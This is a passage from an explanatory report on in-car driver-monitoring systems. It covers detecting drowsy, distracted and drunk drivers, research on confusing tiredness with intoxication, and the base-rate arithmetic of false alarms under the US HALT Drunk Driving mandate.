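Force on the steering wheel is another fallback signal. A hand resting on the rim can pull the wheel slightly to one side, and the sensor can register that force even if the driver is asleep. This could explain why a car missed a sleeping driver whose hands were on the wheel, but officers in Langley and Ottawa reported that the drivers' hands were off it. If those cars were relying on steering wheel force, they should have warned the driver once the permitted hands-off time ran out.

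Lane position doesn't help detect a sleeping driver either while the car is steering itself. The software could instead look for the small movements that people make when awake, such as glances at the mirrors. A driver who hasn't moved for two minutes is more likely to be asleep than one who has been still for ten seconds.

### What manufacturers admit about hidden eyes

Mazda's manual gives an unusually frank list of things that can interfere with the driver-monitoring camera: glasses, hats, long hair over the eyes, side light, backlight, oncoming headlights, a hot cabin and other devices that emit near-infrared light.

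The camera that checks for drowsiness also supports part of Mazda's Smart Brake Support, which helps the driver brake. Something that hides the driver's face could therefore affect both features.

Kia and Nissan also warn about things that cover or narrow the eyes. Tesla's page about its drowsiness warning lists fewer face-related problems, perhaps because that warning relies heavily on lane position. The shorter list doesn't mean that Tesla's cabin camera works better when drivers wear sunglasses.

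Mazda's wording, that the systems "may not operate normally", doesn't specify whether they will give false alarms or no warning at all. Drivers most need to know this because a false alarm at least alerts them that the camera is having trouble, whereas without a warning they may assume that the system is still working.

### Assume attention, warn, or withdraw assistance

Engineers have to decide what the car does when it can't see the driver's eyes. If it assumes the driver is attentive, it won't annoy people who wear sunglasses, but it may let a sleeping driver continue for many kilometres. That assumption is hard to justify in a Level 2 car, where the driver is the only backup.

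The car could warn the driver instead. A message such as "camera cannot see your eyes" is more accurate than a drowsiness alarm, because the driver may be awake. The car could also prompt the driver to respond, for example by pressing a button. An alert driver can do this in a second or two, but a sleeping driver probably won't respond at all. The prompts would have to be frequent enough to limit how long someone could sleep, which would be tiresome for drivers who wear sunglasses on a long drive.

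Withholding assistance is safest before the journey starts. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for example, won't engage until its camera detects both eyes. Some people would have to take off their sunglasses, but they can do that while still driving the car themselves.

Suddenly switching off a Level 2 system that is steering could be the worst choice if the driver is asleep, because it would hand control to someone who cannot take it. It would be better for the car to sound a loud warning, then slow down with its hazard lights on and stop somewhere safe, keeping steering assistance on throughout. Electrek likewise argues that a car that detects a driver nodding off should pull over instead of suggesting FSD.

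### AAA's tests of wheel sensors and cameras

Four years before the Canadian cases, the American Automobile Association's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) compared steering-wheel monitoring with camera monitoring in four cars on a California toll road. A Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester had infrared cameras facing the driver. A Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3 relied on the steering wheel. The Tesla had a cabin camera, but its software didn't yet use it to monitor the driver.

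Four researchers took turns driving at 63 mph (101 km/h) behind a lead car, with a colleague watching the road from the passenger seat. They took their hands off the wheel and held one of two poses for ten minutes. They either faced the road but looked down at the bottom of the wheel, or turned their head down and to the right, towards the centre console. After each alert, the driver paid attention for about five seconds, then resumed the pose.

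The camera systems alerted drivers 50 seconds sooner on average in the first pose and 51 seconds sooner in the second. At that speed, a car travels about 1.4 kilometres in 50 seconds. Drivers in the camera-equipped cars also spent about five times as much of the test engaged in driving. Darkness made no significant difference.

The similar results for the two poses suggest that the cameras were using the eyes as well as the head. The hands were off the wheel in both poses, so the wheel sensors should have reacted in much the same way. The camera cars must therefore have taken about as long to detect lowered eyes as a turned head, although any that also checked the steering wheel might have been reacting partly to the missing hands. Dark glasses would prevent the cameras from using the eyes in the first pose, which is the closer of the two to an upright sleeper's.

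AAA tested inattention, not sleep, so the results don't show how quickly any of these cars would detect a sleeping driver. The software tested is also several years old. Drivers can also evade monitoring deliberately. When AAA's researchers tried to, wheel-based systems allowed an average of more than five minutes of simulated inattention, and camera-based systems allowed more than two.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

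Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road, yet NHTSA confirmed that the system was engaged just before two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night in early 2024. The first crash, in San Antonio on 24 February, killed the driver of the other car. The second, in Philadelphia on 3 March, killed two people.

Pennsylvania police charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence. A camera that checks only the direction of the face and eyes may classify a drunk driver as attentive. Better detection of closed eyes would not solve that problem, because a drunk driver can look straight ahead and still react too late to a stopped car.

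The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated both crashes, said in 2026 that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety, according to a headline in Claims Journal. That undercuts the argument that the systems' benefits make up for lapses in supervision, though it does not mean that they make driving more dangerous.

### Whether automation makes drivers sleepier

Automation leaves the driver with less to do, which could cause sleepiness. AAA cites the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that people perform worse when they have too little or too much stimulation. It also cites research by Biondi and colleagues, who found that people responded more slowly when using a Level 2 system than when driving manually. Slow responses can come from distraction as well as sleepiness, so this is only indirect evidence.

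*Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* (Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues, 2021) compared manual and Level 2 driving on a Swedish motorway with 89 drivers, by day after a full night's sleep and at night when short of sleep. With automation, drivers rated themselves slightly sleepier and blinked for longer. But most of the sleepiness came from driving at night without enough sleep, and automation had little or no effect on rested drivers by day.

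The Canadian cases don't necessarily contradict this. Most happened in daylight, several in rush hour, but that is when other motorists and police are most likely to see into a car. A driver asleep on an empty road at 3 a.m. has few witnesses. Some of the daytime drivers may also have been badly short of sleep.

In an ordinary car, a driver who sleeps for more than a few seconds is likely to leave the lane, and may wake up or crash. A Level 2 car can keep going long enough for someone to film the sleeping driver, so videos of sleeping Tesla drivers could become more common even if people fell asleep no more often than before.

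## Telling a drunk driver from a tired one

Drinking and lack of sleep impair driving in similar ways. *Classification of Fatigued and Drunk Driving Based on Decision Tree Methods* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which 18.5 hours awake worsened driving about as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 grams per decilitre, and 21 hours about as much as 0.08, the usual US limit. Someone who gets up at six in the morning and drives home at three the next morning has been awake for 21 hours. A monitoring system could correctly classify this person as unfit to drive but mistake their tiredness for drunkenness.

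### Signs that overlap

The table compares how alcohol, drowsiness and distraction usually affect a driver. The last column is a rough judgement of how well each sign separates them.

| Sign | Alcohol | Drowsiness | Distraction | Value for separating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyelid closure | Lids may droop | Eyes closed for longer, lids move more slowly | Looking down can resemble closed eyes | Poor |
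| Blink length | Longer | Longer | Not a main sign | Poor for alcohol and drowsiness |
| Gaze spread | Concentrated on the road ahead | Varies | Repeatedly away from the road | Good for distraction |
| Eye movements | Fewer, slower, smaller jumps | Can also slow down | Frequent jumps to a phone or screen | Some |
| Lane position | More weaving | More weaving, in episodes | More weaving during the task | Poor |
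| Steering | Changes in small corrections | Fewer small corrections, then large ones | Late corrections after looking away | Some |
| Reaction time | Slower | Uneven, with lapses | Slow while attention is elsewhere | Poor |
| How long the signs last | Steady for 20 to 30 minutes | Come and go over minutes | Seconds | Probably the best |

The best evidence that drunk and drowsy drivers show different signs comes from a University of Iowa driving simulator. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Feasibility of Vehicle-based Sensors to Detect Drowsy Driving*, screened a long list of measures. Two indicated alcohol: the rate of small steering reversals and the share of time spent looking at the centre of the road. Three indicated drowsiness: variation in lane position, the speed at which the eyelids closed, and the time left before the car would cross a lane line.

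However, the drunk and drowsy drivers took part in separate studies. Small differences between them, perhaps in the simulator's hardware or software, shifted the measurements enough that the researchers could not pool the data. A program trained on the pooled data could have learned a shortcut, telling the studies apart instead of detecting alcohol.

Tracking changes during a drive may be more useful, because alcohol levels barely changed while drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness rose and fell from one stretch of road to the next. Even in the daytime sessions, when drivers were supposed to be alert, reviewers attributed 22 per cent of lane departures to drowsiness.

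### How "drunk" can come to mean "not normal"

Developers often train an alcohol detector on two groups, rested sober drivers and drunk drivers. Suppose blinks average 0.20 seconds in the first group and 0.30 in the second. The detector could separate the groups well by classifying any driver whose blinks average more than 0.25 seconds as drunk. But a sober nurse driving home from a night shift might average 0.35 seconds, and the detector would confidently classify her as drunk because it was never trained on tired, sober drivers. Similarly, a yawn detector that was never trained on singing can mistake a singer for someone yawning.

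To correct this, the developers would have to add tired, sober drivers to the training data and label them "not drunk", so that the software would have to learn some difference other than long blinks. The software needs a separate class for tiredness only if the car is supposed to report the cause.

*Estimating Blood Alcohol Level Through Facial Features for Driver Impairment* (Keshtkaran, 2024) used ordinary colour video of 60 people in a driving simulator, labelled by level of intoxication as "sober", "low" or "severe". Software with only those labels has no separate category for tiredness, so it could easily classify a sober driver with drooping eyelids as "low" or "severe".

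### Running an alcohol detector on sleepy drivers

The 2014 study by Brown and colleagues had 72 people drive the simulator three times each: in the daytime, between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m., and between 2 and 6 a.m. The researchers then tested whether a detector trained on drunk drivers could separate the daytime drives from the late-night ones. It scored 0.46, where 0.5 is chance.

This doesn't show that the detector avoided mistaking tiredness for drunkenness, because a detector that called almost everyone drunk, day and night, would also score about 0.5. Drowsiness detectors scored little better on the same test, with 0.58 for PERCLOS and 0.54 for brain waves, partly because some people were alert at 3 a.m. and others were sleepy at noon.

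The researchers also tried to separate alcohol from drowsiness. The alcohol data included only four drives by people who were sleepy but sober, too few to compare with the drunk drivers, so the researchers compared people who were drunk and sleepy with people who were only drunk. Their software could distinguish the two groups. This is evidence that alcohol doesn't hide the signs of sleepiness, but it doesn't show whether a car would mistake a tired, sober driver for a drunk one.

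The later NHTSA study by Brown and colleagues came closer to answering this. Its alcohol data came from 108 people who drove at alcohol concentrations of 0.00, 0.05 and 0.10 grams per decilitre, about a week apart. The researchers trained a detector on roughly three quarters of the participants and tested it on the rest. The detector scored 0.50, no better than chance, until the researchers adjusted the measurements to each driver's sober driving, which raised the score to 0.78. At the chosen threshold, the adjusted detector caught 89 per cent of the intoxicated cases but also flagged 41 per cent of the others.

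The researchers then ran a two-stage alcohol detector on the drowsiness recordings, in which everyone was sober. The first stage classified five-minute stretches of driving and correctly labelled 91 per cent of them as not drunk. The second stage smoothed these results over time, assuming that a driver who was drunk a few minutes ago is probably still drunk. After smoothing, only 11 per cent of the results were correct, and the rest labelled sober drivers as drunk.

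The researchers call this an anomaly and suggest that adjusting the second stage might fix it. The smoothing may have stretched a few mistaken results across most of a drive. Smoothing is reasonable for alcohol, which takes hours to wear off, but it also prolongs any false alarm.

When the researchers added head position to the inputs, the detector correctly classified 100 per cent of the drowsiness cases as not drunk. (The report labels this figure "sensitivity", but it must be specificity, because there were no drunk drivers to detect.) The researchers don't specify whether this version adjusted for each driver's normal behaviour. Without that adjustment, the head-position version had caught only 2 per cent of drunk driving in the alcohol data. If the adjustment was missing here too, the detector may have scored 100 per cent only because it almost never classifies anyone as drunk.

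The drowsiness detector had the opposite problem. Before smoothing, it classified 79 per cent of the cases in the alcohol study as drowsy, and 66 per cent when head position was added. Some of those drivers probably were drowsy, since they drove late at night and many had been drinking, but nobody had labelled their drowsiness in a way that allowed a check.

### Drunk drivers on a Swiss test track

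The strongest test of alcohol detection on unfamiliar people is *Moving Beyond the Simulator* (Deuber, Langer and colleagues, 2025). In it, 54 people drove a Volkswagen Touran on a closed track in Switzerland, beside a driving instructor with a second set of pedals. An infrared camera behind the steering wheel recorded each driver's eyes and head, and the car's network supplied steering, pedal and speed data.

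Thirty-one of the participants drove sober, then drank vodka and orange juice. They drove again once their alcohol level had peaked and fallen below 0.075 grams per decilitre, and a third time after it had fallen below 0.035. The software summarised each minute of driving in 580 measurements. The researchers tested it on each driver in turn after training it on the others.

It scored 0.84 at detecting any alcohol and 0.80 at detecting a level above 0.05, or 0.79 and 0.75 with the camera alone. The signs it relied on match earlier findings on drunk people. Their eyes made fewer and smaller jumps and rested longer on each spot, and their steering became more erratic. The table shows how often the software flagged the drivers at its standard threshold.

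| Alcohol level | Flagged as having drunk | Flagged as above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Moderate, below 0.035 | 70 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Severe, above 0.05 | 83 per cent | 64 per cent |

The software flagged a larger share of driving as the alcohol dose rose, so it was clearly detecting something related to alcohol. But it flagged sober people far too often for a car to act on a single minute's result, and it missed more than a third of the driving above 0.05.

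The drinkers always drove sober first, so the software might have learned to recognise practice on the track, tiredness or the afternoon sun instead of alcohol. To check, the researchers had 23 other people drive three times without alcohol. Twelve received a placebo, and the other eleven knew they were sober. Once the training data included these drivers, the score for detecting any alcohol fell from 0.84 to 0.80, while the score for the 0.05 limit stayed the same. Part of the first result may therefore have come from the order of the drives. Some doubt remains because the new scores still cover only the drinkers, whose sober drives all came first.

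These control drivers were at most mildly tired. The study included no night driving and no sleep-deprived group, so it can't show how often the software would misclassify an exhausted driver as drunk.

The track study followed up a simulator experiment with 30 people, which Koch, Maritsch and colleagues reported in *Leveraging driver vehicle and environment interaction*. In the simulator, their camera-only system scored 0.88 for any alcohol and 0.79 for the 0.05 limit, 0.09 and 0.04 higher than on the track. The simulator had a laboratory eye tracker, while the Touran had a camera similar to those in production cars.

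Gaze should remain more useful than steering data as cars take over more of the driving. Deuber and colleagues cite a Volvo test-track study by Tivesten, Broo and Ljung Aust, which found that alcohol affected where people looked both when they were driving and when the car was.

Newer American studies have also focused on the eyes. Brown, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship of measures of eye behavior and driving performance*, tested a driver-monitoring camera on 36 people as their breath alcohol fell through four levels. Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment*, compared such eye measurements with the judgement of police officers, using 36 adults at five levels from zero to 0.100 grams per 210 litres of breath. Officers are a sensible comparison because they also have to judge drivers by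 appearance. But both experiments compared only levels of alcohol, and testing whether drunkenness and tiredness can be confused would require a separate group of tired, sober drivers.

### Sorting alert, tired and drunk drivers

Yao and colleagues tested the same drivers alert, fatigued and drunk. Twenty-two men aged 20 to 35 drove a simulator in Beijing five times: alert, at 2 a.m. after about 18 hours awake, and at alcohol levels of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. The researchers used speed and lane position on straight roads and bends to build decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no rules. One tree separated alert drives from abnormal ones, and another separated fatigued drives from drunk ones.

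The first tree correctly classified 21 of the 22 alert drives and 79 of the 88 others. The second correctly classified 20 of the 22 fatigued drives and 63 of the 66 drunk ones. The table below shows roughly what the two trees would achieve in sequence, if the first tree misses fatigued and drunk drives at the same rate and the one misclassified alert drive is counted as drunk.

| Actual state | Classified as alert | Classified as fatigued | Classified as drunk | Total |
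|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 21 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| Fatigued | 2 | 18 | 2 | 22 |
| Drunk | 7 | 3 | 56 | 66 |

Each row shows how the system classifies one kind of driver. It gets 18 of the 22 fatigued drives right and calls two drunk. The columns show how far to trust each result. Of the 59 drives the system calls drunk, 56 are, or about 95 per cent. Overall, it gets 95 of the 110 drives right, or 86 per cent.

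These results come from the same drives that the researchers used to build the trees. When they tested the trees by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a tenth of the data for testing, the second tree's error rose from about 6 to 25 per cent. Labelling every drive "drunk" would give the same error rate, since 22 of the 88 drives were by fatigued drivers. The experiment therefore provides no real evidence that the tree can separate tired drivers from drunk ones.

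Even the 25 per cent may be too optimistic. Each man contributed four of the 88 drives, so a random split could have put the same man's drives in both the training and test data. The rules are also hard to apply outside the simulator because they require measurements from bends with radii of 200 and 500 metres, which a driver might not come across for an hour.

A better experiment would test the same people in four states: rested and sober, rested and drunk, tired and sober, and tired and drunk. The last state matters because people often drink in the evening and drive home late. Every drive should take place at the same time of day, as far as that is possible with tired people, and the final test should use people whose data were not used to develop the software.

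### Illness, medicine and disability

Low blood sugar is one of the more worrying conditions that an alcohol detector might mistake for drunkenness, because a person with diabetes can need urgent help. Deuber and colleagues mention that other researchers detected low blood sugar in drivers with the same approach, analysing a minute of data at a time. The alcohol studies have not ruled out that an alcohol detector would respond to low blood sugar, though this doesn't prove that it would.

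Nausea could also cause some of the changes that researchers attribute to drunkenness. *A neuropsychological instrument measuring age-related cerebral decline in older drivers* notes that alcohol's side effects closely resemble car or simulator sickness, and in that study alcohol made people sicker in the simulator. Weaving seems to be a more direct effect of alcohol. It increased by 8.7 cm for each gram of alcohol per litre of blood, or about 7 cm at the common US limit, independently of sickness.

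Medicines could defeat the most promising way of telling alcohol from drowsiness. Brown and colleagues noted in 2014 that many over-the-counter medicines cause a steadier drowsiness than ordinary lack of sleep does. A driver on a sedating allergy tablet might therefore have drooping eyelids without the usual ups and downs, a pattern closer to that of alcohol. The researchers recommended testing their detectors on people who had taken medicines or illegal drugs. The University of Iowa now has projects on monitoring systems meant to identify cannabis as well as alcohol, drowsiness and distraction.

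Ahlström, Anund and Sjörs Dahlman write that binge drinking worsens driving the next morning, even when the blood alcohol level is at or near zero. A car that classified a driver with such a hangover as drunk would be mistaken, although the driver would still be dangerous.

Someone with a permanent condition, such as a drooping eyelid, a tremor or involuntary eye movements, could look impaired on every trip even if they are fit to drive. Adjusting the system to each driver's normal should help, as it did in the Iowa alcohol tests, because that normal includes the condition. It would not help with a sudden illness, which departs from the driver's normal just as alcohol does. The Swiss system avoided individual thresholds to protect privacy, and its developers expect it might work less well for people with eye disease.

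### When the cause matters

The cause of impairment makes little difference to many of the car's responses. A message such as "you may not be fit to drive, please stop when it is safe" suits a driver who is drunk, exhausted or ill. Deuber and colleagues suggest that a car could brake earlier to avoid a collision if the driver seems drunk, which would also help a tired driver with slow reactions.

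More specific advice can be wrong. The usual coffee-cup symbol implies that a short break will solve the problem, but neither coffee nor a twenty-minute nap will sober up a drunk driver. Telling a driver with low blood sugar to nap could be dangerous.

Accusing a driver of drinking requires much stronger evidence than saying he is tired. A delivery driver who is tired after a double shift could lose his job if his van reports him as drunk. A breath test could settle whether he had been drinking, so a camera's result might reasonably lead to a test but shouldn't replace one.

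American lawmakers want technology that can keep drunk people from driving, but preventing a car from starting is even harder. The Swiss system needs about a minute of driving and the Iowa one about five, so neither could detect a drunk driver while the car is parked. The Swiss researchers mention stopping the car as a last resort, but say this needs more work because of the false alarms.

### What suppliers claim

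*Assessment of Driver Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment Detection*, a review of 331 technologies, found no commercially available product that could estimate the presence or amount of alcohol. Smart Eye (2025), a Swedish company, has since claimed to sell the first camera-based driver monitoring system that can detect alcohol impairment, using gaze, blinks and eyelid movements. Biometric Update's *Not so fast* reports that the company offers the feature in a unit that fleets can add to commercial vehicles.

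Smart Eye says it trained the software on people driving on a closed track after drinking controlled amounts of alcohol, and checked it on recordings of sober drivers on real roads. This is better than using simulator data alone, but how much it helps prevent false accusations depends on how many of the sober drivers were exhausted, ill or taking medicine.

Smart Eye also argues, in Future Transport News' *The next debate in road safety is about impairment not intoxication*, that cars should measure whether someone is fit to drive, not whether they are over the 0.08 alcohol limit. This is reasonable for a warning, since alcohol affects people differently, but it makes the claim to detect alcohol harder to test. Flagging a sober but very tired driver is a false positive for alcohol and a correct detection of unfitness.

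Optalert's *Measure impairment with precision* claims to separate intoxication from drowsiness, using a different eyelid-based scale for each. Michael Lenné, a co-author of the two recent American eye studies, told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that "the science is in" and that reducing the risks of drunk driving is now a matter of policy, not technology. The published experiments suggest that cameras can detect some effects of alcohol in people they have not seen before, but they don't yet show that cameras can reliably tell those effects from tiredness.

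Smart Eye has begun to study drivers who are both drunk and tired. Lyrheden (2025), in *How We Study What Driver Intoxication Really Looks Like*, describes track tests with a Swedish research institute at alcohol levels from about 0.02 to 0.12 grams per decilitre. Some participants were drunk, and others were both drunk and short of sleep. Her account doesn't mention sober participants who were short of sleep, the group most at risk of being mistaken for drunk.

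## The American impairment-detection mandate and the arithmetic of false alarms

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which Congress passed in November 2021, requires the US transportation department to make carmakers equip new passenger cars with technology that detects impaired drivers and stops or restricts the car. The section is also called the HALT Drunk Driving Act, whose name honors the Abbas family, killed by a drunk driver in a wrong-way crash in 2019. Five years later the department has issued no rule, and no car on sale has equipment that would satisfy one.

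### What Section 24220 requires

A carmaker could comply with a system that monitors how a person drives and accurately identifies whether the driver "may be impaired". It could instead use one that detects a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, or combine the two. Either way, the system must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

The system must also be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it works without direct action from anyone in the car. That rules out the ignition interlock, which makes convicted drunk drivers blow into a tube before the car will start. A sensor in the start button might qualify, because the driver presses the button anyway.

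Whether an alert for a sober but exhausted driver is a false alarm depends on which system the carmaker chooses, because that driver is under the alcohol limit but may well be impaired. In its January 2024 notice, NHTSA treated alcohol, drowsiness and distraction as separate states of impairment and listed distinguishing between them as an unsolved problem.

### The missed deadline

The final rule was due by 15 November 2024. In January 2024, NHTSA had issued only an advance notice, in which an agency asks for information before proposing a rule. It received more than 3,000 comments. The law allows an extension of up to three years, which would move the deadline to 15 November 2027, according to Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*. NHTSA must also report to Congress at least once a year until it issues the rule. Its February 2026 report came 14 months after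 the previous one, and the agency said its findings had not materially changed.

By late October 2026, NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule, a delay Fix (2026) complained about in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*. A proposal must go through public comment before it becomes final, so even the extended deadline looks hard to meet.

The agency's other decisions don't suggest that it is in a hurry. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a law firm's summary, describes a department concentrating on self-driving vehicles and giving most other rules lower priority. An executive order also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one they propose. In late November NHTSA proposed delaying a separate requirement for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in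 New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the agency's head as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Many cars already have automatic braking, but none has passive alcohol detection.

### Why there is no "kill switch" in 2027 cars

The government will not gain the power to switch off people's cars remotely in 2027, as Consumer Reports and *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) both explain. Many social media posts claim that it will, including a video with two million views described by Motor1. No rule yet requires cars from the 2027 model year to have equipment for detecting drunkenness, and Section 24220 doesn't call for a remote switch. The car's own software would decide whether to restrict driving, and PolitiFact reported that police would have no access to the breath and touch sensors then in development.

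The date seems to come from the law's original timetable. Carmakers get two to three years to comply once a rule exists, according to the Independent Institute's *Will the New Impaired Driver Monitoring Requirement Jeopardize Privacy?*. If NHTSA had met its 2024 deadline, the requirement would have started between November 2026 and November 2027. If it issues a rule on the last day of the extension, the requirement would start between November 2029 and November 2030. *NHTSA’s New ‘Kill Switch’ Law Approaches Key Deadline*, published in June 2026 by the car-pricing guide Kelley Blue Book, still said the law would probably take effect late that year or early in 2027.

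The posts have some basis, because the law requires technology that can stop a car from operating. A sober driver whose car won't start is stranded whether an official or a program blocked it.

### What NHTSA told Congress in February 2026

NHTSA's report distinguishes sensors that measure alcohol from cameras that infer its effects. A breath sensor samples the air the driver exhales. A touch sensor shines light into a finger and estimates the alcohol level from the light that returns. PolitiFact describes plans to put the breath sensor in the door or on the steering wheel, and the touch sensor on the ignition button or gearshift.

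The Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS), a partnership between NHTSA and a carmakers' group, has been developing both since 2008. Several states are testing its breath sensors in their own vehicles, but these are "directed" sensors, which need the driver to breathe towards them. No production car has a sensor that can passively detect a level of 0.08.

Camera systems are already common, but NHTSA found that most are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness. The agency knew of one announced effort to put camera-based alcohol detection into production vehicles.

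NHTSA concluded that no commercially available technology detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, and described the error rate around the legal limit as "unacceptably high". Drivers near the limit are hard to classify even with a good sensor, because a small measurement error can make 0.07 look like 0.08. Such an error would rarely make someone who has drunk nothing appear over the limit. A camera, however, can mistake a sober driver for a drunk one, because tiredness alone can produce some of the signs it looks for.

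The agency also lacks a way to test compliance. Under American law, a vehicle safety test must be objective enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether its car will pass. For breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, so testers can repeat the same sample. It is exploring a similar device for touch sensors. But it also needs to measure how the rest of the car affects the sensors, and no production cars have them yet.

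Testing cameras would require entirely new tools. A machine can exhale a set amount of alcohol, but building one that reproduces the effects of drinking on a person's eyes and driving is much harder. Tests with human volunteers would be less repeatable, because two people with the same alcohol level can behave differently.

### One error in a thousand, over 227 billion trips

NHTSA cites estimates that Americans make 227 billion driving trips a year and that there were 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode was one trip, the base rate of alcohol-impaired driving is 0.056 per cent, or about one trip in 1,800.

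Suppose every car had a detector that correctly classified 99.9 per cent of impaired trips (its sensitivity) and 99.9 per cent of sober trips (its specificity). "Sober" trips here include those where the driver has been drinking but is under the limit. The table shows the results for one year.

| Driver's actual state | Flagged as impaired | Not flagged | Total trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 126.9 million | 0.1 million | 127 million |
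| Sober | 226.9 million | 226.6 billion | 226.9 billion |

About 36 per cent of flags would be correct (126.9 ÷ (126.9 + 226.9)), and the rest would be for sober drivers. The detector wrongly flags only one in every thousand sober trips, but there are almost 1,800 sober trips for each impaired one.

NHTSA's estimate is lower. It told Congress that 99.9 per cent accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed, but it didn't show how it reached that range. The range would fit the early years of a mandate, when few cars had the equipment. If detectors covered 1 to 10 per cent of trips, there would be 2.3 to 22.7 million false flags a year.

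Limiting false flags to one million a year across all cars would require a false positive rate of 1 million ÷ 226.9 billion, or about one in 227,000 sober trips. That is a specificity of about 99.9996 per cent. NHTSA hasn't decided what accuracy it will demand, but it knows of no technology whose makers claim accuracy close to 99.9 per cent.

In the Swiss track experiment by Deuber and colleagues, the software for the 0.05 limit flagged 64 per cent of impaired driving and 16 per cent of sober driving. If every American car made one decision per trip at those rates, the cars would correctly flag 81 million impaired trips a year and wrongly flag 36 billion sober ones, so only about one flag in 450 would be right.

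### What the calculation assumes

The two estimates come from different years, and 2020 was unusual because of the pandemic. The number of impaired trips is also uncertain. If it were twice as high, 53 per cent of the flags would be correct instead of 36 per cent, but the number of false flags would hardly change.

The calculation also assumes only one decision per trip. A system that made an independent decision every five minutes would make four in a 20-minute drive. The chance of at least one false flag would then be 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.4 per cent, and the yearly total would rise to about 900 million.

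With one decision per trip, whether errors are independent affects how false alarms are distributed among drivers, but not how many there are in total. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would get one false flag on average if errors occurred at random. If they all fell on one driver in a hundred, each would get about 100 a year, or two a week. The complaints from drivers with narrow eyes suggest that camera errors can cluster this way.

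The base rate depends on who is driving. Convicted drunk drivers are more likely than others to drive drunk again, so if a detector were fitted only to their cars, its flags would be correct more often. If one in a hundred of their trips was impaired, 91 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026) reports that interlocks have blocked more than 5.7 million attempts to drive since 2006. That is good evidence for screening convicted drivers, but little evidence for or against screening everyone.

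### The case for the mandate

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, bases its case mainly on the number of deaths. MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law* cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. Drunk-driving crashes killed 11,904 people in the United States in 2024, so saving that many lives would mean preventing at least 84 per cent of those deaths. Nearly every car on the road would need the equipment, and it would have to work very well.

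MADD also maintains that the technology already exists. It points out that DADSS gave carmakers a design for its breath sensor in 2025, that the supplier Seeing Machines announced alcohol detection the same year, and that Smart Eye's system is due in two Japanese models in 2028. These are real products or plans, but the announcements don't establish the systems' error rates. MADD estimates that the breath sensor would initially cost $150 to $200 per car, and that new software could cost as little as a few dollars in a car that already has a suitable camera.

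A detector can raise many false alarms and still be worthwhile, because drunk driving is so costly. NHTSA estimates that deaths in alcohol-related crashes cost society about $165 billion in 2023, or about $1,300 for each of 127 million impaired trips. The detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy would wrongly stop 1.8 sober drivers for every impaired driver, so it would do more good than harm if each wrongful stop cost less than about $730 on average. For many people, a wrongful stop would mean a taxi fare and a ruined evening. With the error rates from the Swiss track, a wrongful stop would have to cost less than $3.

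This rough comparison leaves out injuries, which would strengthen MADD's case, and drunk people who would take another car, which would weaken it. An average also obscures the harm to the rare driver who is locked out while fleeing a wildfire or taking a child to hospital. Still, the comparison suggests that supporters could reasonably accept a detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate, but that nobody should want today's camera software to lock people out of their cars.

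### The case against it

Opponents in Congress have tried to repeal the law and to cut off its funding. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, that would have blocked funding. CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles* reports Massie's argument that the systems could mistake safe drivers for impaired ones and disable cars in dangerous conditions. Scott Perry's bill to repeal the mandate, introduced in February 2025, was still in committee when CBT News published *NHTSA’s controversial ‘Kill Switch’ mandate lives on despite missed deadline, repeal effort*.

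The base-rate calculation supports Massie's concern about false alarms. Whether a false alarm would endanger anyone depends on how the car responds, which NHTSA hasn't decided. Blaze Media also objects that the law provides no appeal, no human review and no set time after which a locked car must become usable again. NHTSA could address this in the rule but hasn't yet indicated how.

The dispute over privacy is partly about what the law omits. MADD points out that the law doesn't authorise anyone to collect, store or sell driver data, but it doesn't forbid this either. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, warned soon after the law passed that Congress had given regulators so much freedom that the result could be a "privacy disaster".

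Drivers have reason to worry, because carmakers have already collected and sold their driving data without their knowledge, and some people's insurance premiums went up as a result. Consumer Reports supports driver monitoring but wants the data to stay in the car. A detector can work without sending video of the driver to the manufacturer, so a rule could require this without reducing accuracy. False alarms are a harder problem, because NHTSA can't remove them by rewording a rule.

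### Warning, checking again or raising the threshold

Displaying a warning instead of imposing a lockout would leave the number of false flags unchanged but make each one less harmful. Sober drivers would see an annoying message at the start of 227 million trips a year, but they could still drive. Drunk drivers could also ignore the warning. If one in five heeded it, it would prevent about 25 million impaired trips a year instead of 127 million.

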